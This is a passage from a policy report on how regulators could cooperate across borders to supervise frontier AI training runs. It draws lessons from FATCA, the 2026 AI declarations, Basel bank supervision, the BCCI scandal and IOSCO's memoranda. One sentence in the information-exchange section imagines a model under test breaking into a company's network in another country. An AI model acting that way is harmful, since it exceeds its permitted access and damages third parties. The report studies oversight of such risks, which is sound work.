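In exchange, the United States exempts banks in partner countries from the withholding if they follow the agreed rules. If a bank seriously breaks them, the IRS notifies the partner authority, which has 18 months to resolve the violation before the bank loses its exemption. Partners also receive any better terms that the United States later gives another country under the same model. That clause removed one reason to delay signing, since early signers would not be left with worse terms. Either side can withdraw with about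 a year's notice.

The US government treats these as executive agreements and never sent them to the Senate, while many partner countries had to pass legislation. Canada's parliament passed an act in 2014 that overrides most other Canadian laws if they conflict. Two Canadian citizens born in the United States challenged it in court, arguing partly that it allowed unreasonable searches of their bank records. They lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2022.

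More than 110 jurisdictions have a FATCA agreement in force or treated as in force, most of them under Model 1. China reached an agreement in substance in 2014 but had not signed it a decade later. FATCA succeeded in getting countries to participate, but its value to the IRS is less certain. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. Many records lacked a valid taxpayer number, which made them hard to match to a tax return. Some foreign banks also closed the accounts of Americans living abroad to avoid the compliance work.

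Partner governments' main complaint is that the United States sends them less data than it receives. Under the reciprocal version of Model 1, it sends partners some data on their own residents' American accounts, such as interest and American dividends, but not account balances or the identities of the people behind a company that holds an account. In the agreements, the United States acknowledges this gap and undertakes to pursue regulations and support legislation to close it. The Obama administration asked Congress for that legislation several times, but Congress did not pass it. The United States has also not joined the Common Reporting Standard, a system modelled on FATCA through which more than 100 other jurisdictions exchange such data.

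A government negotiating with Washington over AI should check exactly what the United States is promising to do. A promise to support legislation does not guarantee that Congress will pass it. Partners would be safer if their own duty to assist ended when the United States missed a deadline for delivering its share.

FATCA is a limited model for AI. Congress had created a heavy penalty before the negotiations began, and current American AI law has no equivalent. Unlike bank records, evidence about a training run is not standardised. FATCA's timetable would also be too slow to be useful for supervising training. A foreign authority could receive a record from January as late as September of the following year, some 20 months later and long after a 90-day run had ended.

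### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The two main AI texts of late 2026 are both joint declarations, the weakest form of commitment, but they differ in what their signatories said they would do.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the first on 21 September. News reports disagree about who signed it, but the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times described Singapore as the only Asian country involved,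 but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia. The text remained open for endorsement, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the version the Dutch government published a day later listed 21 countries.

Ursula von der Leyen's signature as Commission president does not commit the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which were on the original list. The list did not include France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States or China. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

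The text has three operative clauses, each introduced by "call for". In the first, the leaders call for companies to develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. But testing is mandatory only if a law requires it, and no signatory promised to pass one. The leaders also did not specify how much access is enough. A company could fully meet this demand without telling anyone about a training run until the model was nearly ready for release.

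The second clause is the closest to a promise of cooperation between regulators. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It does not define a serious incident, set a deadline, name a contact point or protect confidential information. Regulators could fill these gaps in an MoU if their own laws let them share the reports.

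In the third clause, the leaders want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore" a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This resembles a conditional commitment, but it specifies neither the threshold nor the response. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate those details, and that the text neither creates a UN agency nor makes testing compulsory.

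Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the leaders had picked the wrong remedy. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers to account under European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He is right about the European Commission, which has had the power to fine these developers since August. His argument is weaker for Kenya, Canada and Singapore, which have no comparable AI law to enforce and would benefit from a shared reporting system if one were built.

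### The Paris call for AI safety and security

President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the second declaration on 9 November, after a meeting of about 50 people in Paris and online. Some reports confused attending the meeting with signing the declaration. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The EU had no official representative there, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

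Only six states signed, according to a Canadian Prime Minister's Office list reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted Japan among the endorsing governments, but Japan is not on that list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatures do not support Macron's claim, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), that he had secured commitments "from everyone".

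Of the six states, only France had not been on the September list. This time ten companies signed too: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also joined. Two of the leading American developers have now made promises alongside foreign governments that their own government has not made. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted, and xAI is not on the list either.

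The signatories made three commitments, which ABC Color's account of the French presidency's communiqué describes in the most detail. The first is a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. It would draw on the existing international network of government AI testing bodies and concentrate on cyber attacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A regulator without its own laboratory could use such a repository immediately. But the most important findings about a dangerous model are likely to be sensitive, and regulators would need a separate confidential channel to share them.

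The second commitment gives developers and policymakers separate tasks, which makes it more specific than the list in the September text. Developers are to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to interrupt a model's operation. Policymakers are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. But the developer still decides when to interrupt a model, and no regulator gains the right to order it.

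Under the third commitment, the signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. This duty is weak because it only requires them to study the mechanism that regulators would need to help each other.

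The communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews observed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its content but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism applies less to the Netherlands, Finland and France, which are in the EU, where the AI Office can already demand information from these companies. Canada, Norway and Bahrain have no comparable supervisor, so a company that ignored its promises there would risk little beyond embarrassment.

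Governments may be able to turn some of this into firmer commitments in 2027, when the United Kingdom chairs the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he wanted AI near the top of the agenda, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover far more of the industry, but its requirements would probably be weaker.

### Clauses for a usable commitment

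Unlike either declaration, the terms below would specify what an official should do when a foreign regulator asks for help. A country could put them in its own statute, and two or more countries could put them in an agreement. The figures are illustrative and would need to be negotiated.

1. **Scope.** The duty covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including runs for internal use, and serious incidents during training or testing. It also covers data centres able to reach that amount in 90 days, which takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Each country can keep a lower threshold in its domestic law.

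2. **Designated authority.** Each government names one body to send and receive requests and gives it the legal power to obtain the information. If a country has no such body yet, the duty towards it begins when it creates one. In the meantime its partners may help voluntarily.

3. **Duty to assist.** The authority "shall" obtain and pass on documents, question the developer or data centre operator, and arrange tests where its law allows. It must do so even if the conduct would be lawful at home. Without that last rule, a country with weak AI laws could refuse almost every request.

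4. **Deadlines.** The authority acknowledges an urgent request within 24 hours and an ordinary one within two working days. It supplies documents within ten working days. If it took 60 days, two-thirds of a 90-day training run would have passed.

5. **Confidentiality.** The receiving regulator uses the material only for supervision and passes it on only with the sender's consent. Model weights stay with the developer, because a copy in a government office would be another target for thieves.

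6. **Grounds for refusal.** A short, closed list covers national security, harm to a criminal investigation and requests outside the scope. The authority gives written reasons and sends whatever it can still share. Some national security exception is unavoidable, and governments will be tempted to overuse it. Publishing the number of refusals each year would at least expose the habit.

7. **Breach.** A complaint leads to consultations within 30 days. If these fail, the other parties may suspend their own assistance to the government concerned. Where a government has promised new legislation, the agreement gives a date, and its partners' duties lapse if it misses that date.

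8. **Review and exit.** The parties review the compute threshold every year. Any party may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must go on protecting the information it has already received.

Most governments could not sign the third clause today because their regulators cannot compel a developer or a data centre to answer questions. A country that is serious about signing in September or November could begin by passing a law that gives its regulator this power.

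## Deciding which regulator acts and enforcing its orders abroad

A regulator with the legal power to compel developers still has to show that its law covers a particular training run. A state can often make rules for conduct abroad that has some link to it. But its officials may not enforce those rules in another state without permission, a limit that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A government with a good legal claim to regulate a training run may therefore still need a foreign regulator to enforce its rules.

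### Grounds for claiming authority over a training run

| Ground | Who can use it | What it covers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | Home regulator | Managers, records and decisions about the whole run | Useless if the home country has no suitable law |
| Location of the data centre | Host regulator | The building, the chips and the local operator | Covers only the computing done there |
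| Ownership of the cloud provider | Country where the provider has its headquarters | Customer and usage records from all the provider's sites | Misses developers that use other machines |
| Origin of the chips | Country that controls exports of the chips or their technology | Future supplies and licence conditions | Little hold over chips already delivered |
| Sale of the model | Country where the customers are | Market access and local revenue | Mostly starts after training and misses internal models |

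Headquarters and territory are the least disputed grounds for jurisdiction. A company's home regulator can act even when all the victims are abroad. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued a Californian online shop that sold only to people in Britain. The FTC (2023) describes the case in a report to Congress and argues that such actions encourage foreign agencies to help in return.

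Ownership of the cloud provider matters because a developer can rent machines in many countries from one company. Belfield described an American requirement to report large foreign computing jobs in data centres owned by American companies. The requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The CLOUD Act still lets American courts demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, a claim that other governments accept less readily.

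Sales in a country can be a strong basis for its regulator to act against a foreign company. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its likely effects in Europe. The US Justice Department had already agreed to allow the merger with some conditions. The companies gave up the deal because they could not ignore the European market.

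### One training run in four countries

Suppose an American developer uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a 90-day training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, then sells the model in the EU. The chips are split equally among four sites, in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, so each site has 25,000 chips and performs about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The example ignores the time a real run would lose while distant sites exchange updates to the model.

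If each host applied a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the computing on its own territory, the developer would not have to notify any of them. Splitting the training across only three sites would not have avoided the threshold, because each site would have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule based on a data centre's capacity would not cover these sites either, because a data centre would need about 32,000 of these chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

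Regulators therefore have to count the compute for the whole run, wherever it takes place. The EU's AI Act does this by using the cumulative computation used to train a model. Host countries could copy that rule and require the developer to report the total and each site's share to every host country's regulator. The regulators would also need to share information with each other, because each data centre operator sees only a quarter of the run. A cloud company that owned all four sites could supply the total from its own records.

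A developer that plans to sell in Europe would have to notify the EU's AI Office of the training run by about day 17. California's law does not require the developer to announce the run, and the American federal testing centre would learn of it only if the developer chose to disclose it. None of the four countries hosting the chips is known to require notice of training runs, so the AI Office could know about the run before their governments do.

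No US federal AI regulator has the powers needed to lead, although an American regulator would be the natural choice because the managers who control all four sites are in the United States. The AI Office has stronger powers, but they depend on the planned sale. One of the hosts could lead if the other three agreed, though nothing obliges them to.

No supervisor today has an express power to halt a training run. Suppose the host countries had passed laws granting that power, and Britain alone used it on day 30 of a 90-day run across four sites. The remaining work would be 60 days at four sites, or 240 site-days. The other three sites could finish it in 80 days, so the run would end on day 110 instead of day 90.

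| Hosts that halt their site on day 30 | Days the other sites need | Run ends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Day 90 |
| One | 80 | Day 110 |
| Two | 120 | Day 150 |
| Three | 240 | Day 270 |
| Four | No sites left | Run stops |

Even an incomplete group of hosts could therefore delay the training, as long as the developer could not rent replacement chips elsewhere. The developer might well try to, and moving the model would not take long. A model with a trillion weights stored in a 16-bit format takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. The extra data needed to resume training would take a few hours. One enforceable order to the developer's managers would be simpler than four orders to data centres.

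### How bank supervisors divided the work

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements, agreed on a division of work known as the Concordat. Its weaknesses showed in 1982, when Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed. Italian authorities protected depositors in Italy but disclaimed responsibility for the debts of the bank's Luxembourg subsidiary, according to a United Nations analysis reported by SUNS (1992), a news service on trade and development.

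The revised Concordat, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), starts from the rules that no foreign bank office should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. It divides the work by legal form and type of risk. A branch is part of its parent bank, so the home country's supervisor is mainly responsible for its solvency, meaning whether it can cover its debts. The host country's supervisor takes the lead on liquidity, meaning whether the branch has enough cash to make payments when due. A subsidiary is a separate company, so both supervisors watch its solvency.

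The home supervisor also examines the bank's worldwide business as a whole (consolidated supervision). If the host finds the home supervision inadequate, it can set conditions for the foreign bank or forbid the bank to operate there. If the home supervisor finds the host's supervision inadequate, it should extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from staying.

This division would suit AI quite well. A rented data centre resembles a branch, because headquarters makes the important decisions. The home regulator could supervise the model and the developer's safety practices, while the host regulator oversaw physical security and the data centre's operator. If a foreign subsidiary designed and trained its own model, both regulators would need to supervise that work.

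The Concordat only made recommendations, however. The Basel Committee acknowledged that bank secrecy laws and holding companies could leave gaps in supervision, and the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) used those gaps.

BCCI's holding company and one of its main banks were chartered in Luxembourg, another main bank was chartered in the Cayman Islands, and managers ran most of the business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains why no supervisor took charge. Luxembourg left the group alone because the group did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as foreign. BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors.

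In 1988 supervisors from the United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college, a standing group that coordinates the supervision of one bank, and others joined later. But a college can only combine the powers and information its members bring, and this college's members did not always share what they knew.

In early 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about heavy losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank agreed to a rescue with BCCI's owners in Abu Dhabi and kept the problem secret from about a million depositors. It also withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had requested about BCCI's hidden links to an American bank, which delayed the Federal Reserve's full investigation by about eight months. The Bank of England then let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators could not get the records. Authorities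 finally closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, when a Manhattan prosecutor was about to file charges that would have caused its collapse anyway.

The Bank of England had an incentive to stay silent, because bad news could have started a run on the bank. A government that wants its leading AI developer to stay ahead would have a similar reason to hide a failed safety test. A college for AI would need to place a firm duty on its members to disclose such results, because they are least likely to volunteer the worst ones.

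The closure was also hard to coordinate. The BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) says that the home supervisor mainly decides when to close a bank but may need host supervisors to act at the same time, and some of them may lack the power to act urgently. It suggests that supervisors consider closing a bank outside business hours, so that fewer payments are left half complete. AI regulators would also need to agree on an exact time to close a developer's sites, or the developer could transfer the model out of the first site to close.

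### Minimum standards and supervisory colleges

In July 1992 the Committee turned parts of the Concordat into four standards that supervisors would expect one another to meet. These are the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992):

1. A capable home authority supervises the whole banking group.
2. Both the home and the host authority consent before the bank opens an office abroad.
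3. Home authorities can collect information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The Basel Committee also decided that if neither authority proposes a different division of work, both have accepted the one in the Concordat and the responsibilities that come with it. A host may still admit a bank with a weak home supervisor, but only if the host supervises the local business itself.

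By these standards, the developer in the example has no adequate home regulator. The four hosts could refuse the training run or supervise it themselves. Supervision would be difficult for any one of them alone, because each has authority over only a quarter of the computing, so they would have to appoint a leader and give it access to the information from all four sites.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, judged that the banking standards did not significantly improve regulation and still left room for banks to avoid it. The Committee also left information sharing to be settled case by case, even though withheld information had done so much damage in the BCCI scandal. The fourth standard was the most useful, because it gave host countries a common reason to turn a bank away. National law made it effective. In 1991 the US Congress passed an act that brought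 foreign banks' state-licensed branches under the Federal Reserve, closing a gap that BCCI had used.

Cooperation between home and host bank supervisors is now Principle 13 of the Basel Committee's core principles, as reproduced by Better Regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 called for a supervisory college for every major cross-border bank. The home supervisor usually chairs the college, whose members compare risk assessments and plan joint work. Each member keeps its own legal powers, and the others cannot outvote it.

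A college for the developer in the example could include the American testing centre, the EU AI Office and an authority from each host. Its members could write down before the run began who receives notices, who questions the developer and who sends a request to halt. That would save time later, but the BCCI college suggests that regular meetings cannot replace a regulator with authority over the whole company.

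### Asking another authority to act

Competition authorities also divide work through comity, the practice of taking another state's interests into account. Under a 1991 agreement, the United States and the European Commission notify each other of cases that affect both and consider each other's important interests before acting. Either authority can also ask the other to enforce its own law against harmful conduct in its own territory, which is called positive comity.

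Under a second agreement, from 1998, the requesting authority will normally suspend its own case while the other authority investigates. That authority should try to obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months.

The best-known request took much longer. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the Commission to look into complaints that European airlines were putting Sabre, an American flight-booking system, at a disadvantage to Amadeus, which they partly owned. The Commission issued formal objections to Air France in 1999 and closed the case in 2000, after the airline promised Sabre equal treatment. Formal requests have been very rare since, and officials mostly rely on informal contact.

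Positive comity would help little in the four-country example. An authority can act on a request only if the conduct breaks its own law. The EU could ask American officials to intervene, but no American law requires approval for a training run.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. *FTC Report Cites Benefits of International Cooperation On Antitrust and Consumer Protection* (2021) notes that most American competition agreements do not let authorities share confidential information or use their investigative powers on each other's behalf. Companies in merger cases often waive confidentiality because they want quick approval in several countries. A developer that wanted to release a model in Europe and America might also waive it, but one that feared that regulators would stop it probably would not.

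In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition agencies issued joint principles on AI markets, as Mobile World Live reported. Each agency promised to use its existing powers, so none gained the right to enforce another's decision.

### How an order reaches a company abroad

A regulator needs someone to address its orders to. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market there (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative checks the provider's documentation, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on data protection,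 online platforms and medical devices use the same arrangement.

The AI Act's version has two weaknesses for supervising training. A company that trains a model only for internal use does not need a representative. And if the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, so the AI Office loses its local contact just as it learns of a possible breach. A host country could require companies to have a representative from the first day of training and to name a replacement before the old one leaves.

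Having a representative is not enough to make a company obey. The regulator must also serve its order, which means delivering it in a way that courts accept. The 1965 Hague Service Convention provides a channel for sending court papers abroad, but only in civil or commercial matters, and a regulator's order may not qualify. Local authorities can make service easier, as when Canada's national police helped the FTC serve court papers on Canadian defendants in a telemarketing fraud case.

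Getting other countries to recognise a regulator's orders is harder than deciding which regulator acts. Courts in the United States, Britain and many other countries generally refuse to collect another state's fines. The European Commission could fine an American developer under the AI Act, but it would have to collect the money from the company's European revenue or assets. To stop work at a data centre in Canada, the Commission would need a Canadian authority to issue an order under Canadian law.

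Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by making promises that their home regulator can enforce. American firms that join a transatlantic data privacy scheme promise to protect European customers' data. The FTC can then treat a broken promise as deception under American law, and it brought such a case against the online retailer CafePress. A developer's public promise to pause training at a host's request might work the same way, though the FTC would still have to decide to bring a case.

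### The SAFE WEB Act

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 is the closest American model for a law on helping foreign regulators. Before the act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not give foreign agencies confidential material from its consumer protection cases. The act lets it do so if the foreign agency promises to keep the material confidential and use it only for enforcement. The FTC can also issue civil investigative demands, which are legal orders for documents or answers, on a foreign agency's behalf.

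The foreign agency must ask the FTC for this help in writing. The suspected conduct must be fraudulent or deceptive, or substantially similar to something that American consumer law prohibits. The FTC can still refuse, after considering whether the agency would help in return, whether assistance would harm the American public interest and whether the conduct is likely to injure a significant number of people.

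By June 2023 the FTC had shared material in response to 175 requests from 43 agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 demands in 67 foreign investigations, an average of about four investigations a year. According to the report's summary, these demands helped agencies in eight countries, but the report lists agencies from ten jurisdictions. Twelve of the 21 agencies listed are Canadian or British. The list includes Japan but not the United Arab Emirates, so one of the four hosts in the example would start without experience of this help.

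In 2014 the FTC used the act to go to court for Canada's Competition Bureau and obtain documents and testimony from an American company. The evidence was for a case about misleading advertising by Canadian phone companies, which ended with more than $24 million in refunds. The record shows that regular cooperation is possible, but the FTC reported it while asking Congress to make its powers permanent. The FTC did not publish how many requests it refused or how long it took to answer the rest.

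The US SAFE WEB Act would cover only part of AI supervision. It might apply to a developer that lied to customers about safety tests, but probably not to one that trained a dangerous model without misleading anyone. The act also excludes competition cases and will expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2012 and 2020.

Legislators could still copy its design for AI. The FTC told Congress in 2012 that Canada had adopted similar provisions in 2010 and that Congress had given the Consumer Product Safety Commission comparable powers in 2008. An AI version would need to cover unsafe training as well as deception.

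### Whether these procedures can keep up with a training run

In the example, the AI Office might not learn about the run until day 17. The table shows how far a 90-day run would have progressed if an authority started each procedure on that day.

| Procedure | Time | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's emergency order on ChatGPT, 2023 | About 1 day | 18 |
| FTC demands for a British case against viagogo, 2018 | 75 days, with some material still missing | 92 |
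| European Commission's interim order against Broadcom, 2019 | 112 days | 129 |
| Target for a positive comity request | 6 months | About 200 |

In the viagogo case, ordinary investigative assistance was still incomplete after almost eleven weeks. Britain's competition authority had sued the Swiss ticket-resale company, and on 13 September 2018 the FTC helped by sending six demands for material to related American businesses. The businesses had supplied only some of it by 27 November, when viagogo agreed to a British court order and the FTC withdrew its demands. Help this slow could support a penalty or a ban on sales, but the AI training run would already be over.

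EU competition law lets the Commission issue urgent orders before the end of a case to prevent serious and irreparable damage. Its order against the chip maker Broadcom, the first of this kind in 18 years, still took 112 days from the opening of the case.

Italy acted much faster. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no European office but had named a representative there, and it blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later after making changes. This is encouraging for host regulators, but OpenAI could comply by switching off access in one country. A host regulator that ordered a halt to part of a training run would be asking the company to give up much more.

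Regulators can also act against a company's local assets or a business it depends on. On 8 October 2008, the day after the Icelandic bank Landsbanki went into receivership, the British government froze its British assets. When consumers complained that same year about a website selling counterfeit designer goods, Australia's consumer regulator contacted the company that had registered the website's address, and the company quickly disabled it. A court froze the sellers' assets within weeks but did not rule against them until December.

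A country that hosts a training run could order the data centre operator to suspend the developer's contract, even if the developer has no staff or money there. The country's law should protect operators from breach-of-contract claims when they comply. Otherwise, they may wait for a court ruling before acting. Cloud contracts could also allow suspension at a regulator's request.

The four hosts could pass matching laws in advance to allow a short emergency pause. The lead authority would send written reasons, and all four would order their operators to pause at the same hour. The order would last 72 hours unless a court extended it to 14 days. The developer would save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, so that it could resume training if the regulators' concern proved unfounded.

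Such a pause would still be expensive. If the computing for a 90-day run costs $500 million, or about $5.6 million a day, a 72-hour pause would cost up to $17 million and a 14-day pause up to $78 million, though the developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. Those sums justify a quick court hearing and some compensation if the regulator ordered the pause without good reason. But a regulator with credible evidence of serious danger should still be willing to order a pause at that cost.

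## Exchanging information about training runs and incidents

A regulator needs evidence before it orders an emergency pause, and much of the evidence about a cross-border training run is in other countries. In the four-country example, each data centre operator sees a quarter of the computing, and the developer keeps its safety tests in the United States. The first sign of trouble could be a model under test breaking into a company's network in a fifth country.

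### What regulators would need to send

| Information | Main contents | Who has it first | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Developer, start date, expected length and compute | Developer | Before the run |
| Compute used | Running total in FLOP and each site's share | Developer and cloud company | Monthly |
| Sites | Addresses, operators and number of chips | Data centre operator | Before the run and after any change |
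| Safety assessment | Tests, results and remaining risks | Developer or outside evaluator | Summary after each assessment; details on request |
| Security breach | What the intruder reached or copied, and whether access continues | Developer or operator | At once if someone has stolen model weights; otherwise monthly |
| Incident | What the model did, which systems it reached and whether it has stopped | Developer or victim | At once if another country may suffer harm |
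| Suspected violation | The rule, the company and the evidence | Regulator | On request, or when a regulator finds evidence that a partner needs |

Routine reports need a standard form so that regulators can compare and add up the figures. Suppose the developer declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole run, but reports from the four sites add up to 4.5 × 10^26. The gap is 45%, more than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, so the regulators would have a reason to ask about undeclared work. Sites also have to report more often than quarterly, because a quarterly report would arrive just as a 90-day run finished.

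When one regulator asks another for information in an investigation, the request concerns one company, and the evidence may be used in court. The requesting regulator has to explain what it suspects, and the other regulator needs the power to compel the company to answer.

An emergency alert has to go out before anyone has all the facts. Regulators should therefore be able to send one without meeting the legal tests for an ordinary request, and to correct it later without penalty. But they can pass on only what they know, and they may not learn of an incident right away. California, for example, usually gives developers 15 days to report one.

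### How securities regulators ask for evidence

Since 2002, securities regulators have had a common system for requesting information from each other for investigations. An insider trader can place orders through a broker in one country and keep the profits at a bank in another, and a regulator used to need a separate agreement with each country to get both sets of records. IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU) set the same terms for all its signatories. About 130 authorities have signed it, and it would take about 8,400 separate agreements to connect every pair of them.

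A regulator applying to join IOSCO's memorandum must first prove that its own law lets it help other regulators. It answers a questionnaire and supplies its statutes, and a team from other regulators checks them. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* explains that the applicant must be able to share transaction records, bank and brokerage records, and the identity of an account's real owner, even where domestic law protects bank secrecy. According to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*, IOSCO listed the regulators that passed in Appendix A of the memorandum and those that still needed legal changes in Appendix B.

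When 67 jurisdictions had passed the review, another 43, or 39% of those reviewed, had failed it. Without this screening, the memorandum would have included dozens of regulators that could not keep their promises. Many countries evidently removed the obstacles later, since 97 of 125 eligible members had signed by 2013, according to Markets Media's *Iosco tightens cross border cooperation*.

A regulator makes a request by writing to a named contact at the other authority. It sets out the facts behind the investigation, the laws someone may have broken, the evidence it wants and why that evidence would help. If the request is urgent, it can use a faster route and confirm the request in writing. The other authority then hands over what it already holds and uses its own powers to get the rest. It cannot refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

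The requesting regulator may use the evidence for the purpose it stated and for related civil, administrative or criminal proceedings. It needs the sender's consent for any other use. It must keep both the request and the evidence confidential outside those proceedings. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for the material, the regulator must warn the sender and claim any exemption the law allows.

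A regulator may refuse a request on four grounds:

- Helping would break its own law.
- The request does not follow the memorandum's terms.
- Its country has already started a criminal case against the same people over the same facts, or has punished them for it.
- Helping would harm the public interest or an essential national interest.

It has to give reasons and consult the other side. An AI agreement would need a narrower version of the last ground.

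IOSCO reserves full membership for securities regulators that have signed its memorandum. In 2013 it also called for gradual limits on non-signatories' influence over its decisions, because they could offer wrongdoers a safe haven, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). A signatory that stops helping other regulators can face a public notice, suspension or expulsion from the memorandum. These penalties work because securities regulators value their place in IOSCO, but AI regulators have no comparable organization yet.

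### Stronger powers and what the numbers prove

IOSCO followed with an enhanced memorandum in 2016, although *IOSCO EMMOU*, from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, dates the approval to March 2017. Regulators that sign it can also obtain and share auditors' working papers, telephone records and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise partners on freezing assets.

Access to audit papers filled a gap. China's regulator had joined the original memorandum in 2007, but in 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still had to bring proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five accounting firms because the affiliates had refused to hand over such papers for fraud investigations.

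Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed IOSCO's enhanced multilateral memorandum of understanding in May 2025, bringing the total to 30 signatories, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). That is less than a quarter of the number that have signed the original memorandum.

AI regulators would need powers similar to those of securities regulators, such as obtaining cloud usage logs and outside evaluators' working papers, interviewing engineers, and ordering a developer to preserve checkpoints it might otherwise delete. A cooperation agreement would be better if it included these powers from the start, since the experience of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) suggests that many members are slow to accept stronger duties later.

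Regulators used the original memorandum to exchange information 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to an IOSCO statement in Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. That is a nearly 100-fold rise over 18 years (the statement gives the period as eight years), or average growth of about 29% a year.

The number of requests shows that regulators use the system, and they would probably stop asking if they never got useful answers. It does not show how often regulators refused requests, how long they took to respond, or how many wrongdoers they punished using the evidence. Some of the growth must come from new members and more cross-border trading. Regulators running a similar system for AI should publish both refusals and response times.

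If AI supervisors faced screening like IOSCO's today, the EU AI Office would come closest to passing. The American and British testing bodies would go on the second list because they rely on developers' consent.

### Trade secrets and information gateways

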